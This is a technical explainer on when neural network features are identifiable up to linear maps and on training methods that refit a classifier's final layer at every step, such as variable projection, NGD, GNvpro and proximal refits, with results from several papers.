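If the final layer ignores no direction, remixing is the only freedom left. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved this for a family of models that includes classifiers and language models. Let two models have features Φ and Φ′, with coefficient rows w_k and w′_k, and suppose they give every class the same probability on every input. The logarithm of the ratio between two classes' probabilities is the difference between their logits, so for any classes a and b

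(w_a − w_b)·Φ(x) = (w′_a − w′_b)·Φ′(x)

Now choose m pairs of classes and stack the row differences into m × m matrices L and L′. This gives LΦ(x) = L′Φ′(x) for every x. If both matrices are invertible, then

Φ′(x) = L′⁻¹L Φ(x)

so a single invertible matrix turns one model's features into the other's. This property is called linear identifiability. The requirement that L and L′ be invertible is the diversity condition, and it needs at least m + 1 classes.

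Many image classifiers, such as ResNet-50 on ImageNet, don't meet that condition, but language models usually do. A language model's classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that can come next. The smallest GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens but only 768 features.

To test the theorem, Roeder and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the linear combinations of two sets of features that correlate best. The mean correlation is 1 if an invertible matrix relates the two sets. In a simulation with 18 classes and two features, the mean correlation between two networks with different random starting weights was close to 1 after about 4,000 training steps. In a larger test, networks learned to match the top and bottom patches of small photographs. The similarity between separately trained networks rose with the amount of data and with width, which ranged from 64 to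 8,192 hidden units. Among four sizes of GPT-2, the features of the last layer were more linearly related than those of three earlier layers, which the theorem does not cover.

### Why near-equal predictions are not enough

The theorem requires identical predictions, which two training runs never produce. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that almost identical predictions are not enough for its conclusion to hold. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities, weighted by the probabilities of one of them.

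In the construction, each class forms a cluster of feature vectors near its own row of W. A second model has the same clusters in a different order around the origin, so no matrix maps one set of features to the other. As the rows of W grow longer in both models, the two models assign a probability close to 1 to the same class for any given input, so the divergence tends to zero while the features stay the same. In a simulation, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the row length increased from 3 to 18, and the mean CCA never exceeded 0.001.

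Linear identifiability depends on the ratios between the probabilities of all classes, including the improbable ones. If a picture is almost certainly a cat, the relative odds of "spaceship" and "chair" hardly affect the divergence or the loss, but they carry much of the information that determines the features. The same construction gives two models whose cross-entropy is arbitrarily close to zero but whose features are not related by any linear map. When the features separate the classes, the loss has no minimiser, so training can only approach the theorem's condition.

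Nielsen and colleagues saw a similar rearrangement in practice. They trained ResNet-18 networks with only two features on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 but a mean CCA of 0.55. In one run, the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in the other, between the automobiles and the horses. The divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, so their predictions were not close despite the nearly equal losses. Two features is also unusually few for ten classes.

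In synthetic tasks, wider networks were more similar to each other in both predictions and features. Nielsen and colleagues also defined a stricter distance between predictions, based on the variation in log-probability differences, and proved that a small value does guarantee similar features. The distances between their CIFAR-10 networks were too large for the guarantee to apply.

### From agreement between networks to the variables behind the data

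Two networks can have matching features that correspond to nothing in the world. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes statistical identifiability, or agreement between training runs, from structural identifiability, or agreement with the unobserved variables that produced the data. These latent variables, or latents, could include an object's position or size. We can write them as a vector z, with the input x = g(z) for some unknown, invertible function g.

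Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, proved that a classifier can recover the latents z up to a linear map. They assume that the latents lie on a sphere and that those of class c cluster around a centre v_c, with density proportional to exp(κ v_c·z), where a larger κ means tighter clusters. They also assume that the centres point in enough different directions and that the network has as many features as there are latent dimensions. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the true class probabilities as softmax(κ v_c·z), which has the same form as the network's output, with z in place of the features. A network that minimises the cross-entropy matches these probabilities, and comparing their log ratios shows that its features are a linear function of z.

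In simulations with 5 latent dimensions, 100 classes and κ = 10, a linear map from the features explained 99.8 per cent of the variance of the latents. The figure fell to 82.1 per cent with 20 dimensions, and to 65.5 per cent with κ = 50, although both settings satisfy the assumptions. Reizinger and colleagues suggest that the samples overlapped too much in the tighter clusters at κ = 50. Tighter clusters also make the labels more certain, which is another possible cause given the result of Nielsen and colleagues.

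They also trained networks on rendered images to predict only an object's category, then tried to recover other factors linearly from the features. For a set of simple 3D shapes, the correlation between predicted and actual object size was 0.99 using a ResNet-18's features and 0.21 using the raw pixels. On dSprites, a set of flat shapes, they recovered scale and both coordinates of position with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. But dSprites has only three categories, so at most two feature directions affect the predictions, and two directions cannot linearly encode three independent factors. At least some of what they recovered must therefore lie in directions that don't affect the predictions, and the theorem does not cover those directions.

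### How many features the latents need

In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) prove four theorems about data with log-linear class probabilities. This means that the true logits are linear in the latents z, so the true probabilities of the K classes are softmax(W*z) for some matrix W*. The rank of W* after row-centring, q, is the number of independent combinations of latents that the labels depend on, and it is at most K − 1.

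If the network has at least q features, every global minimiser has the form

Φ(g(z)) = Az + ν(z)

where A has rank q and ν(z) lies entirely in ignored directions. The part that affects the predictions is linear in the latents, while ν can be any function at all. The proof notes that some network with m ≥ q matches the true probabilities exactly, so every global minimiser must match them too, and log ratios do the rest. Zhou and Klindt place ν in the null space of W rather than of W̄. That is correct only if the rows of W sum to zero, which a penalty on W ensures but cross-entropy alone does not.

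If the network has fewer than q features, the best ones are nonlinear in the latents, except in degenerate cases. Suppose Φ = Az were optimal. With so few features, A maps at least a line of latent vectors to zero. All the logits are zero along that line, so the network predicts equal probabilities there, while the true probabilities vary. Since Φ is optimal, bending it slightly near any of these points cannot lower the loss. Zhou and Klindt show that this can hold all along the line only if the rows of W are identical. But then the network predicts equal probabilities everywhere, and other linear features do better.

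Experiments tested both theorems with q = 8, 64 classes and between 2 and 10 features, using three distributions of latents. With 2, 4 or 6 features, a network with nonlinear hidden layers came closer to the true probabilities than a linear one in every case. With 8 or 10 features, both networks matched them almost exactly.

### When units match single latents

Even with linear recovery, each unit can mix all the latents. Zhou and Klindt give one set of conditions under which each unit is instead a positive multiple of exactly one latent. They assume that the numbers of features, latents and relevant combinations are equal, so no direction is free, and that neither the latents nor the features can be negative. Within each class, the latents must be independent and follow exponential distributions, in which small values are common and large ones rare. The classes must be equally common, and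 the product of the latents' means must be the same in each. Among solutions with the lowest loss and a fixed total variance within classes, training must reach the one with the smallest mean squared activation, a condition they call an energy constraint.

The features equal Az and are non-negative for every non-negative z, so all the entries of A are non-negative. An exponential variable's variance equals the square of its mean, so a unit that copies one latent has a mean square of twice its variance. For a unit that mixes latents, the mean square is more than twice the variance. For example, if z1 and z2 both have mean 1 in every class, z1 has variance 1 and mean square 2. The mixture (z1 + z2)/√2 also has variance 1, but its mean is √2, so its mean square is 3. The energy constraint therefore excludes all mixtures. The variance must be fixed because a network could otherwise keep lowering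 its energy by shrinking its features and enlarging W.

In the tests, a fixed nonlinear network turned 5 latents into inputs, and a 100-class classifier learned from those inputs. Zhou and Klindt paired each unit with a latent and used the average correlation as the score. This score can understate a match when a unit is a curved function of its latent. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) distinguishes this case from simple rescaling. Without weight decay, 3 of 10 runs with ReLU outputs reached a score of 0.90 within a million updates. With a weight decay of 0.03, all 10 did, and the median final score was 0.987.

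Some changes to the assumptions affected the score much more than others. Moderate dependence between the latents left it at 0.968, but flipping the signs of half the latent values at random reduced it to 0.049. Removing the ReLU, so that features could be negative, still gave 0.968 with weight decay, a result the theorem does not explain. Rotating a set of linear outputs changes neither the cross-entropy nor the sum of squared weights, so something else must have aligned the features with individual latents. The optimiser, AdamW, is a likely cause because it rescales each weight's gradient separately.

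Zhou and Klindt's remaining theorem allows more latents than features. It assumes that at most k latents are nonzero at once, and that any 2k columns of the matrix that compresses the latents into the q relevant combinations are linearly independent. Two different latent vectors then differ in at most 2k entries, so they cannot give the same features. For example, three latents might contribute to two features along the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with only one latent active at a time. The feature vector (2, 2) can then come only from the third latent having the value 2. If two latents could be active, it could also come from the first two both having the value 2.

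This assumes that the directions are known, as they were in one of the tests. With 16 latents, 8 features and up to 3 active latents, a sparse solver given A recovered the latents almost perfectly, while ordinary least squares explained about half of their variance. A person inspecting a network has to find the directions too. A method that learned them from the features alone scored about 0.86 when one latent was active at a time, and notably less with two or three. Sparse autoencoders also have to learn the directions, which makes their problem harder than the solver's. The test was also easier than a real case because the classifier received the latents themselves and did not have to undo an unknown g.

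### How far real networks meet the conditions

Zhou and Klindt looked for indirect signs of recovered latents in real networks, whose true latents are unknown. If two networks both have units that match single latents, the most selective units in one should have close counterparts in the other. They scored each unit's selectivity automatically and found the unit's highest correlation with any unit in the other network. These two measures were positively related in all twelve comparisons among four vision models, and more weakly related among three language models. In recordings of 58 and 110 neurons from the visual cortex of two macaques, the correlations between the two measures were 0.135 and 0.158, and neither was statistically significant.

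This is weak evidence for the theorems. Selective units could recur across networks for other reasons, such as similar architectures and similar images. The theorems also don't apply to two of the vision models, because DINOv2 learns without class labels and the VGG-19 units don't come from the last hidden layer. Reizinger and colleagues predicted most human-annotated factors from the features of two ImageNet classifiers with better than chance accuracy, but some, such as brightness, could also be predicted from untrained networks or raw pixels.

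The theorems apply to global minimisers of the loss with unlimited data, but real training has finite data and may not reach a global minimum. They also assume that the true class probabilities are log-linear, which gives every class some probability on every input, whereas most photographs have one clearly correct label. When Zhou and Klindt tested feature numbers and sparse recovery, they trained on the true probabilities, which real data sets do not contain.

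The labels alone also don't determine which latents are the true ones. If softmax(W*z) describes the labels, so does softmax((W*B⁻¹)(Bz)) for any invertible B, which makes Bz an equally good set of latents. Only a further assumption, for example that the latents are sparse or independent, makes one set the true one. Zhou and Klindt regard the question of whether a true sparse process lies behind the data as the largest gap in their account.

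### Which measurements survive a remix

Someone comparing two networks can remove much of the ambiguity after training. Nelson and colleagues first apply whitening, a linear map that makes the features uncorrelated and gives each a variance of one, leaving only a rotation or reflection unknown. They then use independent component analysis to look for the rotation that makes the coordinates as statistically independent as possible, which leaves only their order and signs open. They prove that small differences between runs stay small under this procedure. The procedure makes networks comparable, but matching the resulting coordinates to true latents again requires assumptions about the data.

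Other measurements need no such treatment, provided that one knows which changes to the features leave them unaffected. The original and remixed versions of the XOR network make the same predictions, and their features on the four inputs have rank 2 in both cases. One common measure of effective rank differs, at 1.15 for the original and 1.48 for the remix. It is the square of the summed variances along the principal directions, divided by the sum of the squared variances. The distance between the feature vectors of (0,0) and (1,1) also falls from 2.24 to 1, and the first unit is zero on one input in the original but on two in the remix.

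In the table, a rotation may include a reflection, and W always changes to match the features. Kurtosis measures how much of a unit's variation comes from rare, extreme values.

| Measurement | Same after any invertible remix? | Same after a rotation? |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions and cross-entropy | Yes | Yes |
| Span of the basis functions | Yes | Yes |
| Rank of the features | Yes | Yes |
| Best accuracy of a linear probe without a penalty | Yes | Yes |
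| Mean CCA with another network | Yes | Yes |
| Effective rank | No | Yes |
| Distances and angles between feature vectors | No | Yes |
| Mean squared activation, summed over units | No | Yes |
| Sum of squared coefficients | No | Yes |
| Sparsity of each unit | No | No |
| Kurtosis of each unit | No | No |
| Concept a single unit responds to | No | No |
| Effect of deleting a single unit | No | No |

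## Training methods that refit the final layer at every step

The loss leaves many sets of features equally good, so which set a network ends up with depends on how training moves the hidden layers. For training example i, the hidden layers receive the feature gradient

g_i = Wᵀ(p_i − y_i)

so a different W sends them a different signal, even if it makes the same prediction.

Suppose there are two classes, and an example of class 1 has the feature vector (1, 1). Only the difference w between the two rows of W matters, taken as the row for class 1 minus the other row. Setting w to (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2) gives the example a score of 2 and its correct class a probability of 0.881. The gradient of the loss with respect to the features is −0.119w. A descent step therefore raises only the first feature when w = (2, 0), raises both equally when w = (1, 1), and raises only the second when w = (0,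 2).

Joint training changes the final layer's weights W in small steps, so W lags behind the features, and the hidden layers' updates depend on coefficients that no longer fit those features. Refitting removes the lag by solving for the best W, exactly or approximately, each time the hidden layers change.

It also changes what the signal contains. At the best W without a penalty, Σ_i (p_i − y_i)Φ_iᵀ = 0, and multiplying by Wᵀ gives

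Σ_i g_iΦ_iᵀ = 0

Changing each Φ_i by εBΦ_i, for some m × m matrix B, remixes the features slightly. To first order, this changes the loss by ε Σ_i g_i·(BΦ_i), which is zero because it is a weighted sum of the entries of the matrix above. So the gradient with respect to the features has no component that would merely rescale or remix the existing functions. In joint training, by contrast, some of the gradient can go into remixing the features to suit the current W. A penalty on W reintroduces one such component. The matrix above becomes −λWᵀW, and descent enlarges the features because larger features need smaller coefficients.

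### Why the refit needs no derivative

Write W*(θ) for the best coefficients given θ, and L*(θ) = L(W*(θ), θ) for the loss they achieve. Since W* changes with θ, it might seem that gradient descent on L* has to differentiate through the whole refit. The chain rule shows otherwise:

∇L*(θ) = (dW*/dθ)ᵀ ∇_W L(W*, θ) + ∇_θ L(W*, θ)
= ∇_θ L(W*, θ)

The first term vanishes because the gradient in W is zero at the best W. This is the envelope theorem. In practice, we can find W*, hold it fixed, and run ordinary backpropagation. The derivation assumes that W* exists and varies smoothly with θ, which a penalty on W ensures.

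We can check that holding the best coefficient fixed gives the same derivative as refitting it, using the squared loss (1 − wφ)² + w² with one feature φ and one coefficient w. At φ = 1, the best w is ½. If we hold w at ½, the derivative with respect to φ is −2w(1 − wφ) = −½. If we instead substitute the best w for each φ before differentiating, the loss becomes L*(φ) = 1/(φ² + 1), whose derivative at φ = 1 is also −½.

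Alternating exact refits with gradient steps on θ is therefore the same algorithm as gradient descent on L*. Holding W* fixed while differentiating gives the correct result only for first derivatives, so a method that uses the curvature of L* must still account for how W* changes with θ.

If the solver stops early, the first term does not vanish. Newman and colleagues tested the effect on a small residual network by comparing the change in L* predicted from the gradient with the actual change, for smaller and smaller steps. The two agreed as expected only when the solver's tolerance was tight. However, even with a loosely fitted W, the computed gradient is the exact gradient of the ordinary joint loss at that W, so a small enough gradient step on θ still lowers that loss. An accurate fit matters more for methods that treat W as a known function of θ.

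### From least squares to cross-entropy

Golub and Pereyra introduced this idea in 1973 as variable projection, a method for least-squares problems in which some parameters enter linearly. Under squared loss, the best W projects the targets onto the span of the current functions, which gives the method its name. Researchers had tried it on small neural networks by 1997.

Cyr and colleagues revived this approach in 2019 for deeper networks. Their method, LSGD, alternates between solving for W by least squares and taking a gradient step on θ, for which they used Adam. When many matrices fit equally well, the solver returns the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. They fitted a sine wave 16 times with LSGD and 16 times with joint training. After the same number of iterations, LSGD's loss was typically several orders of magnitude lower, although in a rare case joint training briefly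 had the lower loss. LSGD worked best with a learning rate about 10 times higher than joint training's for ReLU networks, and about 100 times higher for networks with the S-shaped tanh nonlinearity.

Cross-entropy has no formula for the best W, so Patel and colleagues replaced the least-squares solve in 2020 with a few steps of Newton's method. Their Newton/gradient descent method, NGD, repeats the following on each batch of examples:

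1. Compute the features of the batch with the current θ.
2. Find the gradient G and the Hessian H of the batch loss with respect to W.
3. Solve Hs = −G approximately for the step s, using a fixed number of conjugate-gradient iterations.
4. Try W + s. If the loss does not fall enough, halve s and try again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Hold W fixed and take one Adam step on θ.

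The conjugate-gradient method builds up s one direction at a time and needs only products of H with vectors, so a program never has to store H. This matters for large classifiers such as ResNet-50 on ImageNet, whose last layer has about two million coefficients and would have a Hessian with four trillion entries. The halving in step 4, known as backtracking, keeps Newton's method from overshooting.

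Patel and colleagues found that solving Hs = −G to a tight tolerance led to overfitting, whereas stopping after a fixed number of iterations improved validation accuracy. Solving the damped system (H + εI)s = −G gave similar gains. They published no figures for the tight solves, and only speculated that the loose ones regularise training implicitly.

The algebra supports that guess. The damped step minimises Newton's local quadratic approximation to the loss plus (ε/2)‖s‖², which penalises moving far from the previous W. Stopping conjugate gradients early has a similar effect, because s grows longer with each iteration. Since NGD fits W to the current batch only, a shorter step preserves more of the fit to earlier batches. It also keeps W finite when the batch is separable and no W minimises the loss.

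Patel and colleagues compared NGD with joint training by Adam on three sets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. They tuned both methods with the same automatic search and trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, in batches of 1,000. In a network with hidden layers of 128 and 10 units, both methods ended at similar validation accuracy on all three sets, but NGD reached it sooner. On CIFAR-10, it matched joint training's best validation accuracy in about a quarter of the iterations. NGD gave the same speed-up in a small convolutional network, whose first layers slide the same small filters across the whole image, and its test accuracy there was 1.76 percentage points higher than joint training's.

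An NGD iteration requires more computation than an Adam iteration. The search selected four to seven Newton steps per batch, each with one to three conjugate-gradient iterations. These steps reuse the batch's features, so they need no extra passes through the hidden layers, and Patel and colleagues judged the added computation to be relatively small. But they had no optimised software for NGD and postponed timing it. The search also selected a lower learning rate for NGD than for joint training on every task, whereas Cyr and colleagues had found the opposite for LSGD. One possible reason is that NGD's W changes with each batch, which makes the signal to the hidden layers noisier.

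### Using curvature in the hidden layers too

GNvpro, which Newman and colleagues developed at about the same time, also extends variable projection to cross-entropy, but it solves for W much more accurately. Each solve starts from the previous solution and has a target of reducing the gradient in W by a factor of ten billion.

For θ, it uses a Gauss–Newton method, which estimates curvature by treating the network's output as a linear function of the parameters near the current point. Because W depends on θ, this linear approximation has to include dW*/dθ. Differentiating the condition ∇_W L = 0 with respect to θ gives

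∇²_W L · (dW*/dθ) + ∂(∇_W L)/∂θ = 0

which is a linear system for dW*/dθ. GNvpro solves it cheaply by reusing an approximate factorisation of the Hessian from the refit.

Newman and colleagues tested GNvpro on Indian Pines, an image of farmland recorded in 220 wavelength bands. The task is to assign each pixel to one of 16 crops or other materials. GNvpro's test accuracy was more than two percentage points higher than Adam's, with 60 per cent as many passes through the network. Refitting W took 6.4 per cent of the training time. A Gauss–Newton method that updated W and θ together misclassified every pixel of the three rarest classes. Newman and colleagues credit GNvpro's better result to the refit, which uses all the training pixels, including those of the rare classes. Because they split the pixels at random, many test pixels lie next to training pixels, which probably raises the accuracy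 of every method.

CIFAR-10 was a harder test. On a network with two convolutional layers, the test accuracies were:

| Method | How it treats W | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with Nesterov momentum, tuned | Joint steps | 72.95% |
| GNvpro | Refit | 68.05% |
| L-BFGS | Refit | 67.28% |
| Adam | Joint steps | 66.34% |

L-BFGS estimates curvature from recent gradients, and by the envelope theorem, computing those gradients doesn't require the derivative of W*. Its accuracy was within one percentage point of GNvpro's, which suggests that refitting the final layer mattered more than using Gauss–Newton for θ. Gauss–Newton without the refit never exceeded 30 per cent accuracy, even on the training images.

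Tuned SGD nevertheless beat GNvpro by almost five points. GNvpro overfit more, but SGD also had the highest training accuracy, 76.50 per cent, so overfitting cannot be the whole explanation. Refitting the final layer can make an otherwise failing optimiser work, but the result can still be less accurate than a simple method with a well-chosen learning rate.

### When W fits the batch too well

Patel and colleagues used batches of 1,000 images, and Newman and colleagues used batches of 10,000 for CIFAR-10. With small batches, refitting can leave the hidden layers with no training signal. When the feature vectors in a batch are linearly independent, refitting with the squared loss and no penalty fits the batch exactly, so the gradient passed back through W is zero. ResNet-18 has 512 features in its last hidden layer, so this can happen with any batch of up to 512 examples.

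Two examples might both have the feature value 1 but have targets 2 and 0. If the final layer is fit to both together, the best coefficient is w = 1. This leaves an error on each example, and the gradients push the first feature up and the second down, which moves both predictions toward their targets. If each example is its own batch, refitting gives w = 2 and then w = 0. Both fits are perfect, so the hidden layers receive no gradient and never learn to tell the examples apart.

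More generally, the average loss with a separate W for each batch cannot exceed the loss with the best shared W, because every batch could use the shared one. Refitting W on each batch therefore minimises a loss that can be lower than the loss with a single W for all inputs, which is what the network uses at test time. Newman, Chung and colleagues (2021) proved in *slimTrain* that if W is optimal for all the data, a gradient step on θ can use a small batch, because the batch gradient equals, on average, the gradient of L*. But computing such a W means passing the whole training set through the network after every change of θ.

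GNvpro's remedy is to use large batches and change them often. On CIFAR-10, Newman and colleagues drew a new batch every few steps, and each time the gap between training and validation loss almost vanished. When they kept the same batch, the training loss continued to fall but the validation loss levelled off.

slimTrain works with small batches by remembering the feature vectors of recent ones. Leaving out its regularisation, it chooses the W that minimises

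Σ_batch ‖y_i − WΦ_i‖² + Σ_memory ‖(W − W_t)Φ_j‖²

where W_t is the previous matrix. The second sum penalises any change in W that would alter the predictions on recent batches. The stored features are slightly out of date, because θ has moved since the network computed them, but reusing them avoids further passes through the network. A penalty on W, whose strength the method sets automatically at each step, completes the objective. The published method covers only the squared loss, and its tests are on regression and data compression. In one of them, a network had nine output coefficients to fit. With batches of one example and little memory, W overfitted each example and training oscillated.

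Galashov and colleagues simplify the memory to a single term. Their proximal method minimises

Σ_batch ‖y_i − WΦ_i‖² + λ‖W − W_t‖²

which has the closed-form solution

W = (YΦᵀ + λW_t)(ΦΦᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Here the columns of Y and Φ are the batch's targets and feature vectors, respectively. The new term does not depend on θ, so the envelope theorem still holds. In the example with targets 2 and 0, starting from w = 1 with λ = 9, the first refit gives w = (2 + 9)/10 = 1.1 and the second gives 0.99. The weight stays close to the best shared value, and each example's error still propagates back to its feature.

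The proximal term penalises every change in W equally, whereas slimTrain penalises only changes that affect recent predictions. It also resembles NGD's damping, except that λ limits the distance moved in the whole refit and ε limits each Newton step. Smaller batches need a larger λ. On QM9, a set of about 133,000 small molecules with 12 properties to predict, λ values around 1,000 worked well across batch sizes. A refit with an ordinary penalty on ‖W‖² failed to reach a reasonable error with small batches and performed as well as the proximal refit only at a batch size of 2,048.

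### What the closed form gains and costs

The advantage of a refit over a gradient step depends on the features, and Galashov and colleagues prove a bound on it for the squared loss. Suppose, for example, that feature space has two directions, the squared singular values of the feature matrix are 1 and 9, and the error that W could remove is divided equally between the directions. Even with the best learning rate, one gradient step on W then removes only 61 per cent of what the refit removes. If the singular values are equal, one gradient step can remove as much as the refit. Refitting therefore helps most when the features vary much more in some directions than in others.

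To use the method for classification, Galashov and colleagues treat the label vector y_i as a regression target and predict the class with the largest output. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and also tried refitting W under cross-entropy with a few steps of L-BFGS.

| Update of W | Loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Joint gradient steps | Cross-entropy | 66.2% |
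| 1 L-BFGS step | Cross-entropy | 66.7% |
| 2 L-BFGS steps | Cross-entropy | 67.8% |
| 5 L-BFGS steps | Cross-entropy | 67.9% |
| Closed form with proximal term | Squared | 68.6% |

The L-BFGS rows are close to a new test of NGD's design, which takes a few curvature-aware steps on W for each gradient step on θ. The gain of 1.7 points is about what Patel and colleagues found on a much smaller network. The closed form also did better than joint cross-entropy training on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. With batches of 128, its accuracy was 47.4 per cent, compared with 45.0 per cent for joint training. With batches of 1,024, the figures were 50.4 and 46.2 per cent.

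The advantage disappeared on ImageNet, where, in a single run of a large convolutional network, the closed-form refit beat joint training on the squared loss but trailed joint training on cross-entropy. Galashov and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy may suit classification better, or that researchers have had years to perfect its training recipes. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the refit from that of the loss, because it did not include a refit under cross-entropy.

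In regression on QM9, the benefit of refitting depended on the optimizer and shrank with depth. When SGD updated the hidden layers, the proximal refit reduced the test error from 1.05 to 0.84. With Adam it made almost no difference, with an error of 0.818 against 0.811 for joint training. Galashov and colleagues conjecture that Adam's separate step size for each weight partly makes up for a poor W. In networks with two hidden layers, refitting reduced the error from 1.74 under joint training to 0.93, but with six or nine layers joint training was marginally better.

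They also checked whether refitting weakens or destabilises the gradient reaching the hidden layers. In one QM9 comparison under SGD, the gradient with refitting was 0.82 times as large as in joint training over the first 1,000 steps and 1.12 times as large over the last 1,000. Successive gradients were about equally aligned under both methods. Refitting must therefore have improved the result in some way other than by making the gradient much larger or steadier. These measurements don't show which functions the hidden layers learned.

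Unlike the earlier work on NGD, this study measured running time. Each refit builds and solves an m × m system, so the time it takes depends on the number of features and hardly at all on the network's depth. For ResNet-18 with batches of 1,024 or more, training took 7 to 18 per cent longer than joint training with cross-entropy. With 4,096 features and batches of 32, it took 2.4 times as long. In a 32-layer network with 256 features, each step took only 3.6 per cent longer.

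Extra outputs also add little overhead. Going from 1 to 4,096 outputs raised it from 9.3 to 10.6 per cent, because under the squared loss every output shares the same m × m matrix. Cross-entropy couples the classes through the softmax, so its Newton system for K classes has Km unknowns. The squared loss therefore saves the most computation over cross-entropy when there are many classes, but it has performed worst with a thousand classes.

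### Splitting every layer into its own problem

*A Layer Separation Optimization Framework for Cross-Entropy Training in Deep Learning* (Liu, Ng and Gu, 2026) extends the division to the hidden layers. It gives each hidden layer a set of auxiliary variables, one vector per training example, that stand in for the layer's values before the nonlinearity. A penalty keeps these vectors close to what the layer computes. When the vectors are held fixed, the weights of any hidden layer can be found by least squares. The final layer and the auxiliary variables still need gradient steps, so this method solves the hidden layers exactly and W only approximately, the reverse of NGD.

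The separate problems can all look solved while the assembled network still performs badly, because small mismatches grow as they pass through later layers. Liu and colleagues therefore weight each layer's penalty by the product of the squared norms of all later weight matrices. They prove that the true cross-entropy is then at most the loss they minimise times a constant that depends on the depth and the steepness of the nonlinearity.

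They tested the method on 3,000 points labelled by whether each lies inside a circle, using ten random starts. A network with 20 layers of 10 units reached 99.4 per cent training accuracy with the method and 52.3 per cent with gradient descent on the ordinary loss. The ordinary loss ended at 0.692, almost exactly log 2, which is the loss when both classes are given equal probability. On MNIST, a small convolutional network reached 99.8 per cent training accuracy with the method and 94.4 per cent with gradient descent on the ordinary loss.

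These figures measure how well the methods fit the training data. The baseline was plain gradient descent, without momentum or Adam, and the 20-layer network had neither residual connections nor normalisation, which are commonly used to train deep networks. Liu and colleagues did not compare running times because the two programs ran in different software. The results show that layer separation can train networks on which plain gradient descent fails, but not that it improves on current practice.

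Theory for such methods is also at an early stage. *Block Coordinate Descent for Neural Networks Provably Finds Global Minima* (Akiyama, 2025) proves that a similar layer-by-layer method can make the training loss as small as desired in a network of any depth. The proof covers the squared loss and strictly increasing nonlinearities, and a modified version of the method handles ReLU. Akiyama writes that the framework extends to classification.

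The theorem requires the training inputs to be linearly independent, so the number of examples cannot exceed the number of values in each input. Under that condition, a linear model on the raw inputs can fit any labels exactly. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so the theorem does not apply to it.

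## A two-dimensional experiment in which the learned functions can be seen

Test accuracy measures how well a refitting method works, but it doesn't show which functions the hidden layers compute. For a photograph, each basis function depends on thousands of pixel values, so nobody can plot it. With only two input numbers, each basis function is a surface over a square, and a colour map shows all of it. Patel and colleagues trained a small two-input classifier with joint training and with NGD, their refitting method. They plotted all six basis functions from each method, and the two sets look very different.

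### The data and the network

The task comes from Haber and Ruthotto (2017), in *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*. They started from "peaks", a demonstration function in the program MATLAB whose graph has several hills and hollows:

peaks(x) = 3(1 − x1)² exp(−x1² − (x2 + 1)²) − 10(x1/5 − x1³ − x2⁵) exp(−x1² − x2²) − ⅓ exp(−(x1 + 1)² − x2²)

Haber and Ruthotto evaluated the function on a 256 × 256 grid with both coordinates between −3 and 3, and divided the points into five classes by the function's value. The classes look like the height bands on a contour map, and some have curved or irregular outlines. They drew 1,000 points from each class and set aside a fifth of them for validation.

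Patel and colleagues used the unit square instead and trained on 5,000 points. Shrinking the original square to this size leaves the classification problem unchanged but multiplies every slope by six, so slopes measured in the two versions are not directly comparable.

The network has three hidden layers of 12 units and a fourth of 6, whose outputs are the basis functions. Every hidden unit uses the tanh nonlinearity, which keeps its output between −1 and 1. The network also uses batch normalisation, which rescales the hidden values over each batch. The final layer has 5 × 6 = 30 coefficients.

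Each training step used all 5,000 points, so W could not overfit a small batch. NGD took five Newton steps on W, each with three conjugate-gradient iterations, and then one Adam step on the hidden layers. Patel and colleagues call the other method GD, for gradient descent, but it also used Adam, updating W and the hidden layers together. Both methods used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, so they differed only in how they updated W.

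### What the plots show

Patel and colleagues trained the network 16 times with each method and plotted the mean accuracy and its standard deviation. NGD's accuracy rose much faster in the early iterations. After many iterations the two methods had similar training accuracy, but NGD did better on the validation points.

The learned functions shown are from one run of each method. Joint training reached 99.3 per cent training accuracy and 96.2 per cent validation accuracy, and NGD reached 99.6 and 98.0 per cent. NGD made only about 15 fewer mistakes on the 5,000 training points, but its validation error was little more than half that of joint training.

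Each of the six functions from joint training is almost flat over large regions and changes abruptly along the boundaries between classes. The functions from NGD vary gradually across the square, and no single one follows those boundaries as closely.

Although NGD's functions are smooth, they combine into probability maps with sharp, well-placed class boundaries. In the maps from joint training, outlines of the individual functions remain visible, and some classes receive probability far from their points. Joint training also misclassifies large parts of the square, especially in the class whose training points are most thinly spread. If every class has the same number of points, as in Haber and Ruthotto's data, that class covers the largest area. Mistakes there can fill much of the map but lower accuracy only modestly when it is computed from equal numbers of points per class.

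Patel and colleagues attribute the difference to how NGD separates the two tasks. A dedicated solver finds the coefficients, so gradient descent only has to improve the functions. They argue that this regularises the functions, and that the smoother functions generalise better.

According to this explanation, refitting produces smooth functions, and smooth functions improve validation accuracy. The 16 runs support the difference in accuracy. The evidence for the difference in smoothness is one pair of plots and a statement that other networks trained the same way gave similar results. Patel and colleagues did not report a measure of smoothness or vary smoothness separately from the training method.

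Haber and Ruthotto did better than NGD's 98.0 per cent on this kind of data, reaching about 98.8 and 99.1 per cent with networks of up to 1,024 layers. They too alternated between Newton steps on the final layer and a separate update of the hidden layers, but their networks were so different that the comparison provides little evidence about refitting.

### The learning rate

A given learning rate can suit one method better than the other, so comparing them at the same rate may be unfair. In their image experiments, Patel and colleagues found that the best rates for the two methods were far apart.

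| Image task | Best rate for NGD | Best rate for joint training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0015 | 0.0055 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.0005 | 0.0050 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0003 | 0.0032 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 0.0022 | 0.0050 |

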